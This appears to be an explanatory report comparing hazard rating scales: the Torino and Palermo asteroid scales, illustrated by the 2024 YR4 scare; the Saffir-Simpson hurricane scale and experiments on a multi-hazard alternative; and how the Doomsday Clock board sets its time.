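Chesley and colleagues found the Torino scale unsuitable for their daily work of deciding which newly found objects deserved more telescope time. The scale leaves out the date, so an impact possible in 90 days gets the same level as an otherwise identical one possible in 90 years. Its whole-number levels also hide large differences between objects at the same level and exaggerate tiny differences between objects on either side of a boundary. For example, all objects at level 0 get the same rating, although astronomers still have to choose among them.

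They also compared the scale with expected energy, which they defined as impact probability multiplied by energy. By that standard, they wrote, the Torino scale underrates very large impacts and may overrate smaller ones. At its peak, 2024 YR4 had an expected energy of about 0.25 megatons. Apophis, the asteroid that reached level 4 in 2004, would have released roughly 1,000 megatons and had a peak impact probability of 2.7%, so its expected energy was about 27 megatons. That is about a hundred times the figure for 2024 YR4, though Apophis peaked only one level higher on the Torino scale.

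Chesley and colleagues nevertheless thought the simplifications suited the scale's purpose, writing that "these same points make the Torino Scale more effective" with a wide audience. They had no data on audiences, but their opinion deserves some weight because they were proposing a scale of their own and had no reason to exaggerate the existing one's merits.

Their alternative, the Palermo scale, compares an asteroid with the risk that the Earth faces anyway. The background rate *f* is the average number of impacts a year with at least a given energy *E*, in megatons:

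*f* = 0.03 × *E*^(−0.8)

The Palermo value is the base-10 logarithm of the impact probability *p* divided by the background risk over the *T* years until the possible impact:

Palermo value = log₁₀ [*p* ÷ (*f* × *T*)]

A value of 0 means the asteroid is as threatening as the background risk. A value of −2 means it is a hundred times less threatening, and +1 means it is ten times more threatening.

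For 2024 YR4 at its peak, *E* was about 8 megatons, *p* was 3.1% and *T* was 7.8 years:

- background rate: 0.03 × 8^(−0.8) ≈ 0.0057 a year, or one impact in about 176 years
- background risk until the date: 0.0057 × 7.8 ≈ 4.4%
- Palermo value: log₁₀ (3.1 ÷ 4.4) ≈ −0.2

Even when its estimated impact probability peaked at 3.1%, 2024 YR4 was less likely to hit the Earth by December 2032 than some other object of at least the same energy. The Independent made this point in 2025. The comparison gives people a reference point for 3.1%, which neither the percentage nor the Torino level does. It can also mislead, because astronomers can predict when and roughly where a known asteroid would hit and perhaps prevent the impact, which they can't do for an undiscovered one.

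The same odds for an impact 78 years away would have given −1.2, but the Torino level would still have been 3. The descriptions of levels 3 to 6 partly compensate for this, because their advice on who should pay attention depends on how many years remain. But this only helps readers who know the date and look up the description.

### How 2024 YR4 rose to level 3

A survey telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. The three centers soon calculated a chance of about 0.05% that it would hit on December 22, 2032. Their figures differed by less than 20%, but the slightly higher ones from ESA and NEODyS put the asteroid at level 1, while the CNEOS figure put it at level 0. CNEOS also moved to level 1 within a few days. Chesley and colleagues had warned in 2002 that practically indistinguishable cases could get different Torino levels. On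 the Palermo scale, a 20% difference in probability changes the value by less than 0.1.

An asteroid's impact probability usually falls as astronomers collect more data, but this asteroid's kept rising. On January 27 all three centers agreed that it had passed 1%, and the asteroid went straight from level 1 to level 3. NASA notified other US agencies the next evening. On January 29 the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, sent its first warning outside an exercise to the UN's space office, which passed it on to member states.

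These warnings did not depend on the Torino scale. Under its own rule, IAWN issues a warning when an object larger than 10 meters has more than a 1% chance of impact. A separate group of space agencies may start planning a mission when the probability passes 1%, the object is over 50 meters and the impact is less than 50 years away. The group met on February 5 and decided it was too early to recommend a mission, since astronomers could keep observing until April or May.

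According to Borzych, the clearest missed opportunity came earlier, while the asteroid was still at level 1 or below. Astronomers who measure the size and composition of asteroids didn't routinely check the risk lists. Some of them could have observed 2024 YR4 with NASA's infrared telescope in Hawaii until January 2, but they hadn't heard about it. IAWN has since experimented with automatically alerting specialists when an object reaches level 1, starting with 2025 FA22 in April 2025. A crude rating may be enough for these alerts, because they only have to prompt an expert to look at the detailed figures.

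The probability peaked on February 18, when CNEOS calculated 3.1%, ESA 2.8% and NEODyS 2.3%. A new observation that evening lowered the CNEOS figure to 2.5%. By February 20 it was well below 1%, and on February 24 NASA gave other agencies the all-clear. Micheli and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to observations with some of the world's largest telescopes, because the asteroid had become too faint for other telescopes.

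### What the press made of it

NASA made few public statements at first, to avoid dramatizing an impact that would probably not happen. ESA released information somewhat earlier and advised European spokespeople to point out that a 1% chance of impact also means a 99% chance of a miss. At least 75 news reports followed over the next four weeks. Reporters often asked why the probability kept changing.

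Borzych judged the coverage mostly accurate, although one newspaper redrew a map of possible impact sites to include countries that were not on the original, and some smaller papers copied the error. Borzych, an Air Force colonel on a fellowship at NASA, interviewed 36 specialists and read 900 emails. He did not survey the public, so his review does not show whether readers understood the coverage. It is also NASA's assessment of its own performance.

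In the review's list of press coverage, many headlines and web addresses mention "odds" or "chances", several call the asteroid a "city killer", and one calls it a "world breaker". None names the Torino scale. Some of the articles explained the asteroid's Torino level in their text, but the headlines suggest that editors thought a percentage was simple enough.

The asteroid stayed in the news because it might hit the Moon instead. Astronomers put the chance of a lunar impact at 3.8% in spring 2025 and 4.3% that June. The Torino scale covers only impacts on the Earth, so it gave this risk no level. NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact using Webb telescope observations from February 18 and 26, 2026. The asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometers from the Moon, give or take 800, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026), and it can't hit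 the Earth for at least 100 years. More than six months after NASA's announcement, the news site bdnews24.com published an article titled *Earth is in the clear, but 'city killer' asteroid could still hit the moon* (2026).

### Why a probability can rise before it vanishes

Suppose the orbits that fit the data place the asteroid somewhere along a thin strip of space 2,000 Earth-widths long, with every position equally likely. The Earth fills one of those widths, so the impact probability is 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. Then a new observation shows which half of the strip contains the asteroid. If the Earth is in the other half, there is no risk of impact. Otherwise, the probability doubles to 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. After six such observations, either an impact has been ruled out or its probability has risen to about 1 in 31, or 3.2%.

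The probability rises as astronomers rule out possible misses and falls once they rule out the possible hits too, though the asteroid hasn't changed. How high it gets depends partly on their instruments. Lance Benner, a radar specialist, told Borzych that the Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, would have had a reasonable chance of keeping 2024 YR4 from reaching level 3.

A run of increases in the impact probability is no reason to expect another. If a probability is sound, today's value equals the average of the values it might take tomorrow, weighted by their likelihood. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. In the example, 0.05% is the average of 0% and 0.1%. If astronomers expected tomorrow's figure to be higher on average, they would already have a reason to raise today's.

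This property limits how often a small probability can grow into a large one. Let *q* be the chance that an asteroid now at 0.05% ever reaches 3.1%. If the probabilities are calibrated, 3.1% of the asteroids that reach that figure go on to hit the Earth. The chance of reaching 3.1% and then hitting is therefore *q* × 3.1%. It can't be greater than the asteroid's total chance of hitting, which is 0.05%:

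*q* × 3.1% ≤ 0.05%

*q* ≤ 0.05 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 1.6%

At most about one in 62 such asteroids should reach impact odds as high as 2024 YR4's. The strip example gives a similar figure, a 1 in 64 chance that the Earth stays in the strip through six halvings.

Astronomers could use this limit to check their methods without waiting for an impact. If far more than one in 62 of the objects they put at 0.05% later reached 3.1%, something would be wrong with the estimates. The check would miss some faults, such as all the probabilities being ten times too high at every stage, because the ratio between 0.05% and 3.1% would be the same.

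Two of NASA's figures from January 2025 are hard to reconcile by this reasoning. Around January 12, Davide Farnocchia, who calculates orbits at CNEOS, estimated a 70% chance that the impact probability for 2024 YR4 would rise above 1%. If so, the current probability should have been at least 70% of 1%, or 0.7%, but CNEOS's estimate on January 21 was 0.55%. The 0.55% may have been too low, since ESA and NEODyS soon gave figures close to 0.9% or above, or the 70% may have been too high.

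Torino levels, unlike probabilities, have an expected drift. At its peak, 2024 YR4 had a 96.9% chance of ending up at level 0 and a 3.1% chance of ending up at level 8. Its expected final level was therefore about 0.25, far below the level 3 it had at the time. People who see a level 3 should expect it to fall, and according to the official text, reassignment to level 0 is the most likely outcome. But someone who sees only the numbers will see one alarm after another come to nothing. Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's near-Earth object program, complained in 2005 that the public sees that NASA predicts an impact "and then the next day withdraws the impact probability" (Adler, 2005, *Impact risk scale revised*). Most research on how repeated false alarms affect trust concerns other hazards, such as storms.

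False alarms will probably become more common. Two new observatories, the Vera C. Rubin Observatory and NASA's NEO Surveyor, should together find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current telescopes. Asteroids now reach level 1 two or three times a year. Borzych's experts disagreed about the increase, with estimates from several cases a year to one a month, because the same telescopes may also rule out impacts faster.

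### Earlier scares and the 2005 rewording

The July 2002 scare over asteroid 2002 NT7 concerned a possible impact on February 1, 2019. The asteroid's Palermo value could be positive while its Torino level was barely above 0 because very large impacts are so rare. The background risk of a million-megaton impact over those 16.5 years is about 1 in 130,000. An impact probability of 1 in 100,000 exceeds that risk and so gives a positive Palermo value, even though the asteroid would almost certainly miss.

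CNN switched from the Palermo to the Torino scale within hours, according to Mulligan and Chapman, but later coverage remained confused. New observations ruled out the impact within days. Mulligan and Chapman thought that astronomers might one day unify the two scales by defining the Torino level as the Palermo value plus 2.5, rounded to the nearest whole number. This formula would give 2024 YR4 a 2, close to its actual 3. But it would give at least a 3 to any object with a positive Palermo value, including 2002 NT7, so it would have made the scare they were writing about worse.

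Apophis, then called 2004 MN4, caused the next alarm, in December 2004. When its probability of hitting the Earth in 2029 passed 1%, it went directly from level 2 to level 4, because level 3 is only for smaller objects. The Space Review's *Revising the Torino Scale* called the 1% threshold "essentially arbitrary" and argued that such jumps would distort public perception. It proposed a letter for the damage and a separate digit for the chance of impact, with the digit also reflecting how many observations astronomers had and over how long a period. The alert ended within days, after astronomers found the asteroid in images taken before its discovery and used them to rule out the 2029 impact. The Indian Ocean tsunami dominated the news that week, so we can learn little from the episode about how people would normally react to a level 4.

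By then astronomers had already rewritten the scale's texts, a change they publicized in April 2005. Binzel said critics had told him that the original was scaring people, "exactly the opposite of what was intended". Interviewed for *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* (Rayl, 2005), he blamed phrases such as "careful monitoring" in the text for level 1. Astronomers understood this as keeping track of the object, but the public thought it meant scientists were worried. The new text calls level 1 "a routine discovery". Under the new text for level 4, the public and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than ten years away, which partly meets the objection about the date. But the calculation didn't change, so the jumps and the wide levels remained.

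Brian Marsden, who worked on asteroid orbits at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, thought new wording was not enough. He told Adler that any meaningful scale had to reflect the orbit's uncertainty, and complained that the numbers for Apophis had been "all over the place from day to day". He proposed dividing the time astronomers had tracked an object by the time left until the first possible impact. He said an event was of no conceivable interest if this "Purgatorio Ratio" was below 0.01.

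Marsden's ratio would filter out many early alarms, because astronomers have tracked most newly found objects for only a few days. It would not have prevented the alarm over 2024 YR4, whose ratio passed 0.01 in late January 2025, a few days before the asteroid reached level 3. The ratio also leaves out the probability and energy of an impact, so it can show when a warning is premature but not how serious the threat is. Binzel objected that a scientist would still have to interpret the ratio for the public, whereas anyone could look up a Torino level as if with a "decoder ring".

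It is still unknown whether people do look it up, or understand it when they don't. No one appears to have published an experiment on how the public reads the Torino levels, before or after the rewording. Mulligan and Chapman noted that critics had focused on the scale's technical weaknesses and neglected the question of whether it informed people. IAWN, the asteroid warning network, includes in its *Supporting Documents* a graduate student's proposal for a different scale that "many think would be more useful" with the public, but it cites no test of that either. Wier and McAleavy, in *Preparedness Stakeholder Perception of Near-Earth Object Risk*, call research on how the public and officials perceive asteroid risk "limited". They plan to interview emergency managers and asteroid experts from spring 2027, and to use the answers to design a questionnaire for the public.

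## How hurricane categories rate storms by wind alone

Researchers have run experiments on hurricane categories of a kind that no one has run on the Torino scale. Hurricanes threaten the same coasts year after year, so many residents know the categories well, and some use them to decide whether to evacuate.

### What a category measures

The Saffir-Simpson scale assigns a storm's category by its maximum sustained wind, which is the highest one-minute average speed at 10 meters above open ground. Herbert Saffir, an engineer, and Robert Simpson, the director of the National Hurricane Center, developed the scale in the early 1970s. Early versions also linked each category to central air pressure and to a range of storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes ashore. Pressure stood in for wind because aircraft did not routinely measure hurricane winds until 1990.

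Accounts differ on when pressure was removed from the scale. Claims Journal (2010) reported that an earlier update had already removed it, while the National Hurricane Center's *The Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* (2021) lists it among the items removed in 2010. The National Weather Service dropped the surge ranges as an experiment for the 2009 season and announced the wind-only version in February 2010 in *New Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale Is Implemented for the 2010 Hurricane Season*. In 2012 it adjusted the wind thresholds slightly to fix unit-conversion problems.

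Forecasters removed surge from the categories because it does not follow wind speed closely enough. Hurricane Ike struck Texas in 2008 as a Category 2 and produced a surge of about 20 feet, while Hurricane Charley struck Florida in 2004 as a Category 4 and produced a surge of only about 7 feet. Ike was far larger, with hurricane-force winds up to 125 miles from its center, compared with 25 miles for Charley. Surge also depends on the coast, so a single figure cannot describe a storm's surge everywhere. The same storm would cause a much greater surge on Florida's Gulf coast than on its Atlantic coast, according to a statement by the National Hurricane Center (2012).

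The category describes only the strongest winds in the storm. Hurricane Wilma reached southwest Florida in 2005 as a Category 3, but most communities around Miami had Category 1 or 2 winds. Alan Stewart, a researcher at the University of Georgia, thinks this makes people overconfident. Someone who sat through the weaker part of a Category 4 may believe that they have survived Category 4 winds and stay home for the next such storm. Stewart offered this explanation in *Perceptions of Hurricane Destructiveness and Self-Reported Likelihood of Evacuation* (2008) but did not test it.

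### What kills people in hurricanes

Wind causes a small share of the deaths. Brennan, Brown and Pope, two officials of the National Hurricane Center and a government hydrologist, compared the causes of direct deaths from tropical storms and hurricanes in the United States over two periods:

| Cause | 1963–2012 | 2013–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Storm surge | 49% | 11% |
| Flooding from rain | 27% | 57% |
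| Wind | 8% | 12% |
| Surf and rip currents | 6% | 15% |
| Other causes | 10% | 6% |

Water kills several times as many people as wind in every version of the figures, but the share of deaths from each hazard depends heavily on the years chosen. Advocates of a new scale usually quote the older figures. Muller, Idzik and colleagues (2026), in *Continental United States direct Atlantic tropical cyclone fatalities*, attribute 36% of deaths between 1963 and 2024 to flooding from rain and 33% to surge. They also found that surge deaths are concentrated in a few storms. Hurricane Ian caused 41 of the 50 between 2013 and 2022. The decline in surge deaths is therefore weak evidence that the surge warnings introduced in 2017 are working.

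The wind category still has some use despite these shares. People may have prevented some wind deaths by taking wind seriously and building for it. Wind can also still kill many people. Hurricane Helene caused 65 direct wind deaths in 2024, the most of any US storm since 1963, and falling trees caused 61 of them, according to EarthSky. Brennan and colleagues also counted nearly as many indirect deaths as direct ones between 2013 and 2022, from causes such as generator fumes and heat during power outages. Three-quarters of the indirect deaths followed hurricanes of Category 3 or above.

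The average hides some disastrous mismatches between wind and surge. Hurricane Katrina had Category 3 winds when it struck the Gulf Coast in 2005, but its surge fitted a higher category on the scale then in use, as a Mississippi flood official pointed out in a release by NOAA (2010), the National Weather Service's parent agency. A resident who looked up Category 3 would have found a surge range that was too low. Katrina's death toll is usually given as over 1,800. *Short-term excess mortality following tropical cyclones in the United States*, which compares deaths after storms with the number expected without them, gives a central estimate of 1,491, with a range from 563 to 3,206.

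Hurricane Sandy was no longer officially a hurricane when it came ashore in 2012, yet its surge reached 3.9 meters. Hurricane Florence weakened from a Category 4 to a Category 1 before it made landfall in North Carolina in 2018. It then dropped 913 millimeters of rain in four days near Elizabethtown, a state record, according to *Projecting changes in extreme rainfall from three tropical cyclones*. Forecasters had warned about surge and flooding all week, but as the winds dropped, some people posted remarks like "It's only a category 2 storm", according to Scientific American's *Hurricane Communication Is as Complex as the Storms Themselves*. The article attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to hold on to the first information one hears. Forecasters know the wind speed of a storm far out at sea before they can estimate its surge, so the public may hear only about wind for days. The posts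 show that some people misread the category, but not how many stayed home because of it.

### How steeply damage rises

People can also misjudge the wind damage itself. Doubling the wind speed multiplies the energy a hurricane releases by about eight, and damage rises even faster. Stewart took these averages from a study of US hurricanes between 1900 and 2005:

| Category | Sustained wind (miles per hour) | Average damage compared with Category 1 |
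|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74–95 | 1 |
| 2 | 96–110 | 7 |
| 3 | 111–129 | 18 |
| 4 | 130–156 | 98 |
| 5 | above 156 | 144 |

The National Hurricane Center simplifies this to a fourfold increase in damage per category. The numbers 1 to 5 look evenly spaced, and Stewart wanted to know whether people think damage also rises in even steps.

Stewart first asked about 350 students to represent the damage from each hurricane category with any numbers they liked. Three-quarters gave figures that rose in roughly equal steps. He then surveyed 402 coastal residents as Hurricane Ernesto approached in 2006. *US Gulf Coast residents underestimate hurricane destructive potential* (Stewart, 2010) puts the share who gave evenly rising figures at 63%, though his 2008 report gives it as 50% in one place and 64% in another.

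For the third study, interviewers telephoned 396 randomly selected residents of 49 Gulf Coast counties in September 2008, between the landfalls of Hurricanes Gustav and Ike. They asked each person to suppose that a Category 1 hurricane did 1 unit of damage to their community, and to rate the damage from the other categories on a scale from 1 to 1,000. Of the 351 who gave complete answers, 40% gave ratings that rose evenly, 44% gave ratings that rose quickly and then leveled off, and only 16% gave ratings that rose ever more steeply. Yet 94% of the whole sample said they had at least some understanding of the categories.

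The telephone answers don't quite support Stewart's conclusion that people underestimate strong hurricanes. Respondents rated a Category 2 at least 100 times as damaging as a Category 1, when the true average is 7 times. The people with the correct curve gave the lowest damage figures overall. Most respondents got the shape of the curve wrong, and Stewart acknowledged that the 1,000-point limit may have encouraged some of the answers that leveled off. The earlier studies, which had no upper limit, are better evidence that people expect equal steps between categories.

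The telephone survey also included an experiment. Interviewers asked a randomly chosen group how likely they would be to leave for a hurricane of each category if officials recommended it. They asked the others the same question but replaced the category numbers with damage comparisons. Instead of "Category 3", these people heard that the storm could now do 18 times as much damage in their community as when it first became a hurricane. For a Category 2, the first group was on average unsure about leaving, while the second group, who heard "7 times", was moderately likely to leave. For a Category 3, the first group was on average somewhat likely to leave and the second moderately likely. The groups did not differ significantly for a Category 5, when most people would leave anyway.

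The wording changed what people said they would do in middling storms, the ones over which people hesitate. But the multiples replaced the category numbers, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to "Category 3" if they understood how fast damage rises. A phrase like "18 times as much damage" might also alarm people because 18 is a large number, whatever they believed about hurricanes before. Stewart advised against using fixed multiples in warnings, since people could ignore the next warning if the predicted damage didn't occur. He recommended keeping the scale and teaching people how fast damage rises, which is not what he tested.

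### A scale with three hazards

The Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale, which researchers proposed in 2021, deals with the missing hazards. Forecasters give a storm separate ratings for wind, surge and rain, each up to 5, with the wind rating taken directly from the Saffir-Simpson scale. They then combine the three into an overall category from 1 to 6:

- The overall category is at least as high as the highest of the three ratings.
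- If two hazards have the same rating, and it is 3 or more, the overall category is at least one level above that rating.
- The overall category is 6 if two hazards rate 5, or if two rate 4 and the third rates 5.

A fictional storm called Theta has winds of 145 miles per hour, a surge of 20 feet and 31 inches of rain. The Saffir-Simpson scale uses only wind, so Theta is a Category 4. On a scale that also uses surge and rain, the wind rates 4 and the other two hazards each rate 5. The overall category on that scale is normally the highest of the three ratings, but Theta is a Category 6 because two hazards rate 5.

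An overall 5 on the storm scale, like a nuclear accident's INES level, doesn't tell readers which of the three scores produced it. The scale's designers reduce this problem by publishing all three scores alongside the overall rating. They also found that their scale matched the damage from past storms better than the Saffir-Simpson scale did. This finding supports the scale's accuracy but isn't evidence of how people would respond to it.

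### The test on 4,000 coastal residents

In *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system*, Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to the new scale. Some of the team had developed the scale, so they had reason to hope it would do well. But the study was a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted its hypotheses and methods before the researchers collected their main data. One of their predictions failed, and this format kept them from quietly dropping it.

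They recruited participants online from 18 Atlantic and Gulf Coast states and Washington, DC, and analyzed the answers of 4,000 people. Participants imagined living in a fictional "Home City" and read warnings for ten fictional hurricanes in random order. Every warning gave the wind speed, the surge in feet and the rain in inches. Some participants also saw the Saffir-Simpson category, while the others saw the new overall category and a separate rating in brackets after each of the three figures. Half of each group also saw a graphic, which made no significant difference to their evacuation intentions.

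After each warning, participants named the storm's main hazard, earning a bonus for correct answers. They also rated how likely they were to evacuate, from 1 (very likely to stay) to 5 (very likely to go), and chose ways to protect their home. The predictions about evacuation rested on six of the ten storms. Four had a new category at least two levels above the old one, and two had the same category on both scales. Component ratings are in brackets:

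| Storm | Wind (mph) | Surge (feet) | Rain (inches) | Saffir-Simpson category | New category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nu | 85 (1) | 10 (4) | 31 (5) | 1 | 5 |
| Phi | 120 (3) | 20 (5) | 12 (2) | 3 | 5 |
| Psi | 120 (3) | 4 (1) | 31 (5) | 3 | 5 |
| Theta | 145 (4) | 20 (5) | 31 (5) | 4 | 6 |
| Sigma | 100 (2) | 4 (1) | 8 (1) | 2 | 2 |
| Tau | 120 (3) | 8 (2) | 8 (1) | 3 | 3 |

Participants given the new scale identified the main hazard for an average of 3.7 out of ten storms, compared with 1.3 for those given the old scale. For the four storms that the new scale put in a much higher category, average evacuation intent was 4.3 with the new scale and 4.1 with the old. For Sigma and Tau, intent was lower with the new scale (2.7) than with the old (3.1), although the researchers had predicted no difference.

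The results for protecting homes were weaker. Across the four storms with much higher categories, people with the new scale chose sandbags slightly more often, averaging 3.24 against 3.16. The p-value was 0.009, above the threshold of 0.005 that the researchers had set in advance. But another planned analysis, of all ten storms, found that the new scale increased sandbag use as the rain and surge ratings rose. Choices about protecting windows hardly differed in the main comparison, as predicted.

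People with the new scale were much better at identifying the main hazard, but the difference partly measures whether people can read a label. They could see the component ratings, and in eight of the ten storms the correct answer was the single hazard with the highest rating. The others had to work out whether 24 inches of rain is worse than a wind of 120 miles per hour. Where two hazards tied, the researchers still counted only one answer as correct. Someone who answered "wind" every time would have scored 2 out of 10, so an average of 1.3 suggests that many people found the question confusing. When the researchers accepted a wider range of answers, the average across both groups doubled from 2.5 to 5, and people with the new scale still scored higher.

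### Two changes at once

The new warnings added a rating for each hazard and also gave eight of the ten storms a higher overall category. No group saw one change without the other, so it is impossible to tell from the experiment how much of the rise from 4.1 to 4.3 came from the higher category. The gain in identifying hazards must come mainly from the component ratings, because readers can't tell from an overall number which hazard is worst.

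The effect of the component ratings alone is clearest for Sigma and Tau, because their overall category was the same for everyone. Adding the component ratings lowered the intention to leave by 0.4 points, twice the size of the increase for the four more dangerous storms. Mol and colleagues suggest that people who see only raw figures tend to overestimate them. For example, eight feet of surge sounds frightening alone but manageable when labeled "Category 2". They had no direct evidence for this explanation and proposed interviews to check it.

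The experiment's design may also have contributed. Each person rated all ten storms, whose categories averaged 2.5 on the old scale and 3.9 on the new one. Tau's Category 3 was therefore above average on the old scale and below average on the new one, so people using the new scale might have seen Tau as one of the milder storms. This contrast would be weaker in a real hurricane season, when people face one or two storms at a time.

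It is hard to say whether the lower figure is a fault, because the experiment had no independent standard for who should leave. If Sigma and Tau were safe to sit out, the new scale spared people an unnecessary evacuation. But an 8-foot surge could drown someone in a low-lying house by the shore, whatever the storm's rating. Across all the storms, Mol and colleagues found that their scale reduced people's intention to leave for categories up to 3 and raised it for categories 5 and 6. They consider the drop at Category 3 worth further study, because many people treat that category as the threshold for leaving. The experiment supports their conclusion that the new scale leads to "more appropriate decisions" well for recognizing flood hazards, but less well for evacuation.

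Testing two more groups would largely show whether the benefit comes from the component ratings or the new overall category. One group would see the component ratings next to the old wind category, and the other would see the new overall category without component ratings. If the component ratings alone produced most of the benefit, forecasters could add them without replacing a scale that people already know.

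The participants also only said what they would do. Ticking "very likely to go" on a website is easier than evacuating, which takes money, transport and somewhere to stay. No storm was threatening the mainland United States during the three days of the study, and the warnings described a town where none of the participants lived. Stewart surveyed people in the middle of an active hurricane season, but he did not check whether they left when Ike arrived.

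### Whether the category predicts who leaves

Huang, Lindell and Prater (2016), in *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, combined 38 studies of real hurricane evacuations with 11 of hypothetical ones. People were consistently more likely to leave if they received an official warning, lived in a mobile home or a risk area, saw the storm's effects or other people reacting to it, or expected severe harm to themselves. The paper's summary of consistent predictors does not mention the storm's category.

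The category could still matter through some of these factors. Officials are more likely to order people out for a strong storm, and residents who hear "Category 4" are more likely to expect harm. A study that accounts for orders and expectations might therefore find that the category itself explains little more. *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?* describes a survey in which the best predictors of the intention to leave were people's beliefs that leaving would keep them safe and that they could get hurt if they stayed. These beliefs explained much more than how dangerous people thought the storm's wind, surge or rain would be. A rating can affect the belief that staying is dangerous, but not whether someone has a safe place to go.

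Mol and colleagues cite a survey about Hurricanes Laura and Sally, both in 2020, in which some people said they typically leave only for a Category 3 or above. Sally was a Category 2 at landfall and brought about 30 inches of rain. Many respondents said the rain surprised them and felt the category had misled them. People's accounts of their own reasons are imperfect evidence, but these answers are what we would expect if some residents use a fixed category as their threshold for leaving.

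Researchers don't yet know how well answers like those in Mol's experiment predict behavior. In *Evacuation from Natural Disasters*, Thompson, Garfin and Silver (2017) reviewed 83 articles, most of them about hurricanes or cyclones. They found that researchers had seldom examined the link between expected and actual evacuation, and that few had followed the same people from before a disaster to after it. A shift of 0.2 points on a five-point scale might therefore mean thousands of additional evacuees from a large city, or almost none.

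### The case for keeping the familiar scale

People already know the Saffir-Simpson scale, which is the strongest practical argument for it. Forecasters can assign a category from a single measurement, which they have while the storm is still far from land. Storms in higher categories also do more total damage on average, as the figures from 1 to 144 show. Mol and colleagues accept the value of familiarity, so their scale keeps numbered categories and leaves the wind ratings unchanged.

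The National Hurricane Center went further in its 2012 statement, rejecting combined scales in favor of separate warnings for each hazard. It argued that each hazard calls for a different response, and that a combined number doesn't indicate which hazard is coming or what to do about it. The new scale partly answers this objection because forecasters would also publish the component ratings, but the objection to the overall number stands. Some evidence from the new scale's supporters also supports separate ratings. Paxton, Collins and Myers (2024), in *Reconsidering the Saffir-Simpson Scale*, recommended separate rating systems for wind, surge and rain after holding focus groups. Jennifer Collins also worked on the new scale and on the experiment with Mol.

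Collins still defends the overall number. In Live Science's *'Now is the time'*, she said that many people base their decision to evacuate on it, "not just the details of the hazard". If she is right, only a higher number will reach people who stop listening after "Category 1", and separate warnings will not. On the National Hurricane Center's view, people would follow a clear surge warning from local officials whatever the category. The experiment did not test the overall number by itself, which could have distinguished these views.

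Evacuation orders make up for part of what the category leaves out. Emergency managers now base evacuation zones on storm surge rather than wind category, Scientific American reports, so residents who follow the orders don't need to interpret the category. Surge-based zones help much less with rain, which has recently killed the most people, often far inland. Helene's flooding and the landslides it caused killed 94 people, 77 of them in the mountains of North Carolina.

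Forecasters have not changed the scale. In March, the National Hurricane Center (2026) published changes for the 2026 season that extend the separate warnings instead. They introduce surge warnings for Hawaii and a new standard forecast map that shows wind watches and warnings inland as well as on the coast. In June, the Houston meteorologist Anthony Yanez (2026), in *Should hurricanes be rated differently?*, called for an update that would count surge and rain. The same week, the Louisiana station WBRZ, in *Category 6 possible in proposed new hurricane scale that considers all hazards* (2026), still described the Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale as a proposal.

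## How a committee sets the Doomsday Clock

Since no event can show that a Doomsday Clock setting was wrong, the case for trusting one rests on how the board reaches it.

### From an artist's eye to a board of experts

The artist Martyl Langsdorf set the first clock's hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*), not because of a judgment about risk. She drew the clock for the Bulletin's cover in 1947, when the publication changed from a newsletter to a magazine. She wanted it to convey the urgency she had sensed among scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, including her husband (The Conversation, 2024).

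Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor and a scientist who campaigned for international control of atomic energy, first moved the hand in 1949, after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. He consulted colleagues and set it at three minutes to midnight. He decided every setting until his death in 1973. The Bulletin's accounts differ about who took over. According to its timeline, the board of directors did, and it was still setting the clock in 1991. Rachel Bronson told The Walrus that the job passed to the Science and Security Board, which does it today.

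The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Science and Security Board sets the Doomsday Clock in consultation with a separate Board of Sponsors, which included eight Nobel laureates in January 2026. Science and Security Board members specialize in nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies. The Bulletin's *Science and Security Board* lists the chair as Daniel Holz, an astrophysicist who belonged to the team that announced the first detection of gravitational waves. Members decide on the time at a November meeting, and the Bulletin announces it in January.

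### What the board considers

Bronson described the task in a 2021 interview, republished as Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026). The Bulletin asks the experts to "set aside all nuance" when they compare the present with earlier years. Few of them know more than one of the fields well, so they debate the threats together.

The statements that accompany each setting cite plenty of data. In January 2026 the Bulletin mentioned carbon dioxide at 150% of its preindustrial level, more than 60,000 heat-related deaths in Europe and the coming expiry of New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. It did not explain how it converts such facts into seconds or how much weight it gives each one, and it attached no probability to the setting.

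Outsiders learn the board's reasons only from these statements. John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor-in-chief, wrote the *2020 Doomsday Clock statement*, and its introduction thanks him for the "strongest possible articulation" of the ideas that members discussed. That phrase describes a persuasive essay, and readers can't tell from the statement whether anyone on the board disagreed.

Explanations given years later can be unreliable too. Bronson told The Walrus that the board moved the hand forward in 2017, instead of back, after Donald Trump's election and the US withdrawals from the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate agreement. But Trump announced both withdrawals after the clock was set that January.

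The list of threats has grown. Nuclear war was the main concern for six decades, although the Bulletin also cited "crises of resources" when it moved the hand in 1980. In 2007 the board formally added climate change, developments in the life sciences, and other emerging technologies. AI was included among those technologies, and by January 2024 the Bulletin named it as one of four key sources of risk, The Conversation reported. The 2026 statement added "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might spread through ecosystems unchecked.

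| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons the Bulletin gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | None; the artist liked how it looked |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | The United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | The two countries signed the START treaty and took most missiles and bombers off high alert |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear war and climate change, made worse by online disinformation and by leaders who rejected negotiation |
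| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mostly the war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders had failed to change course on nuclear, climate, biological and technological threats |
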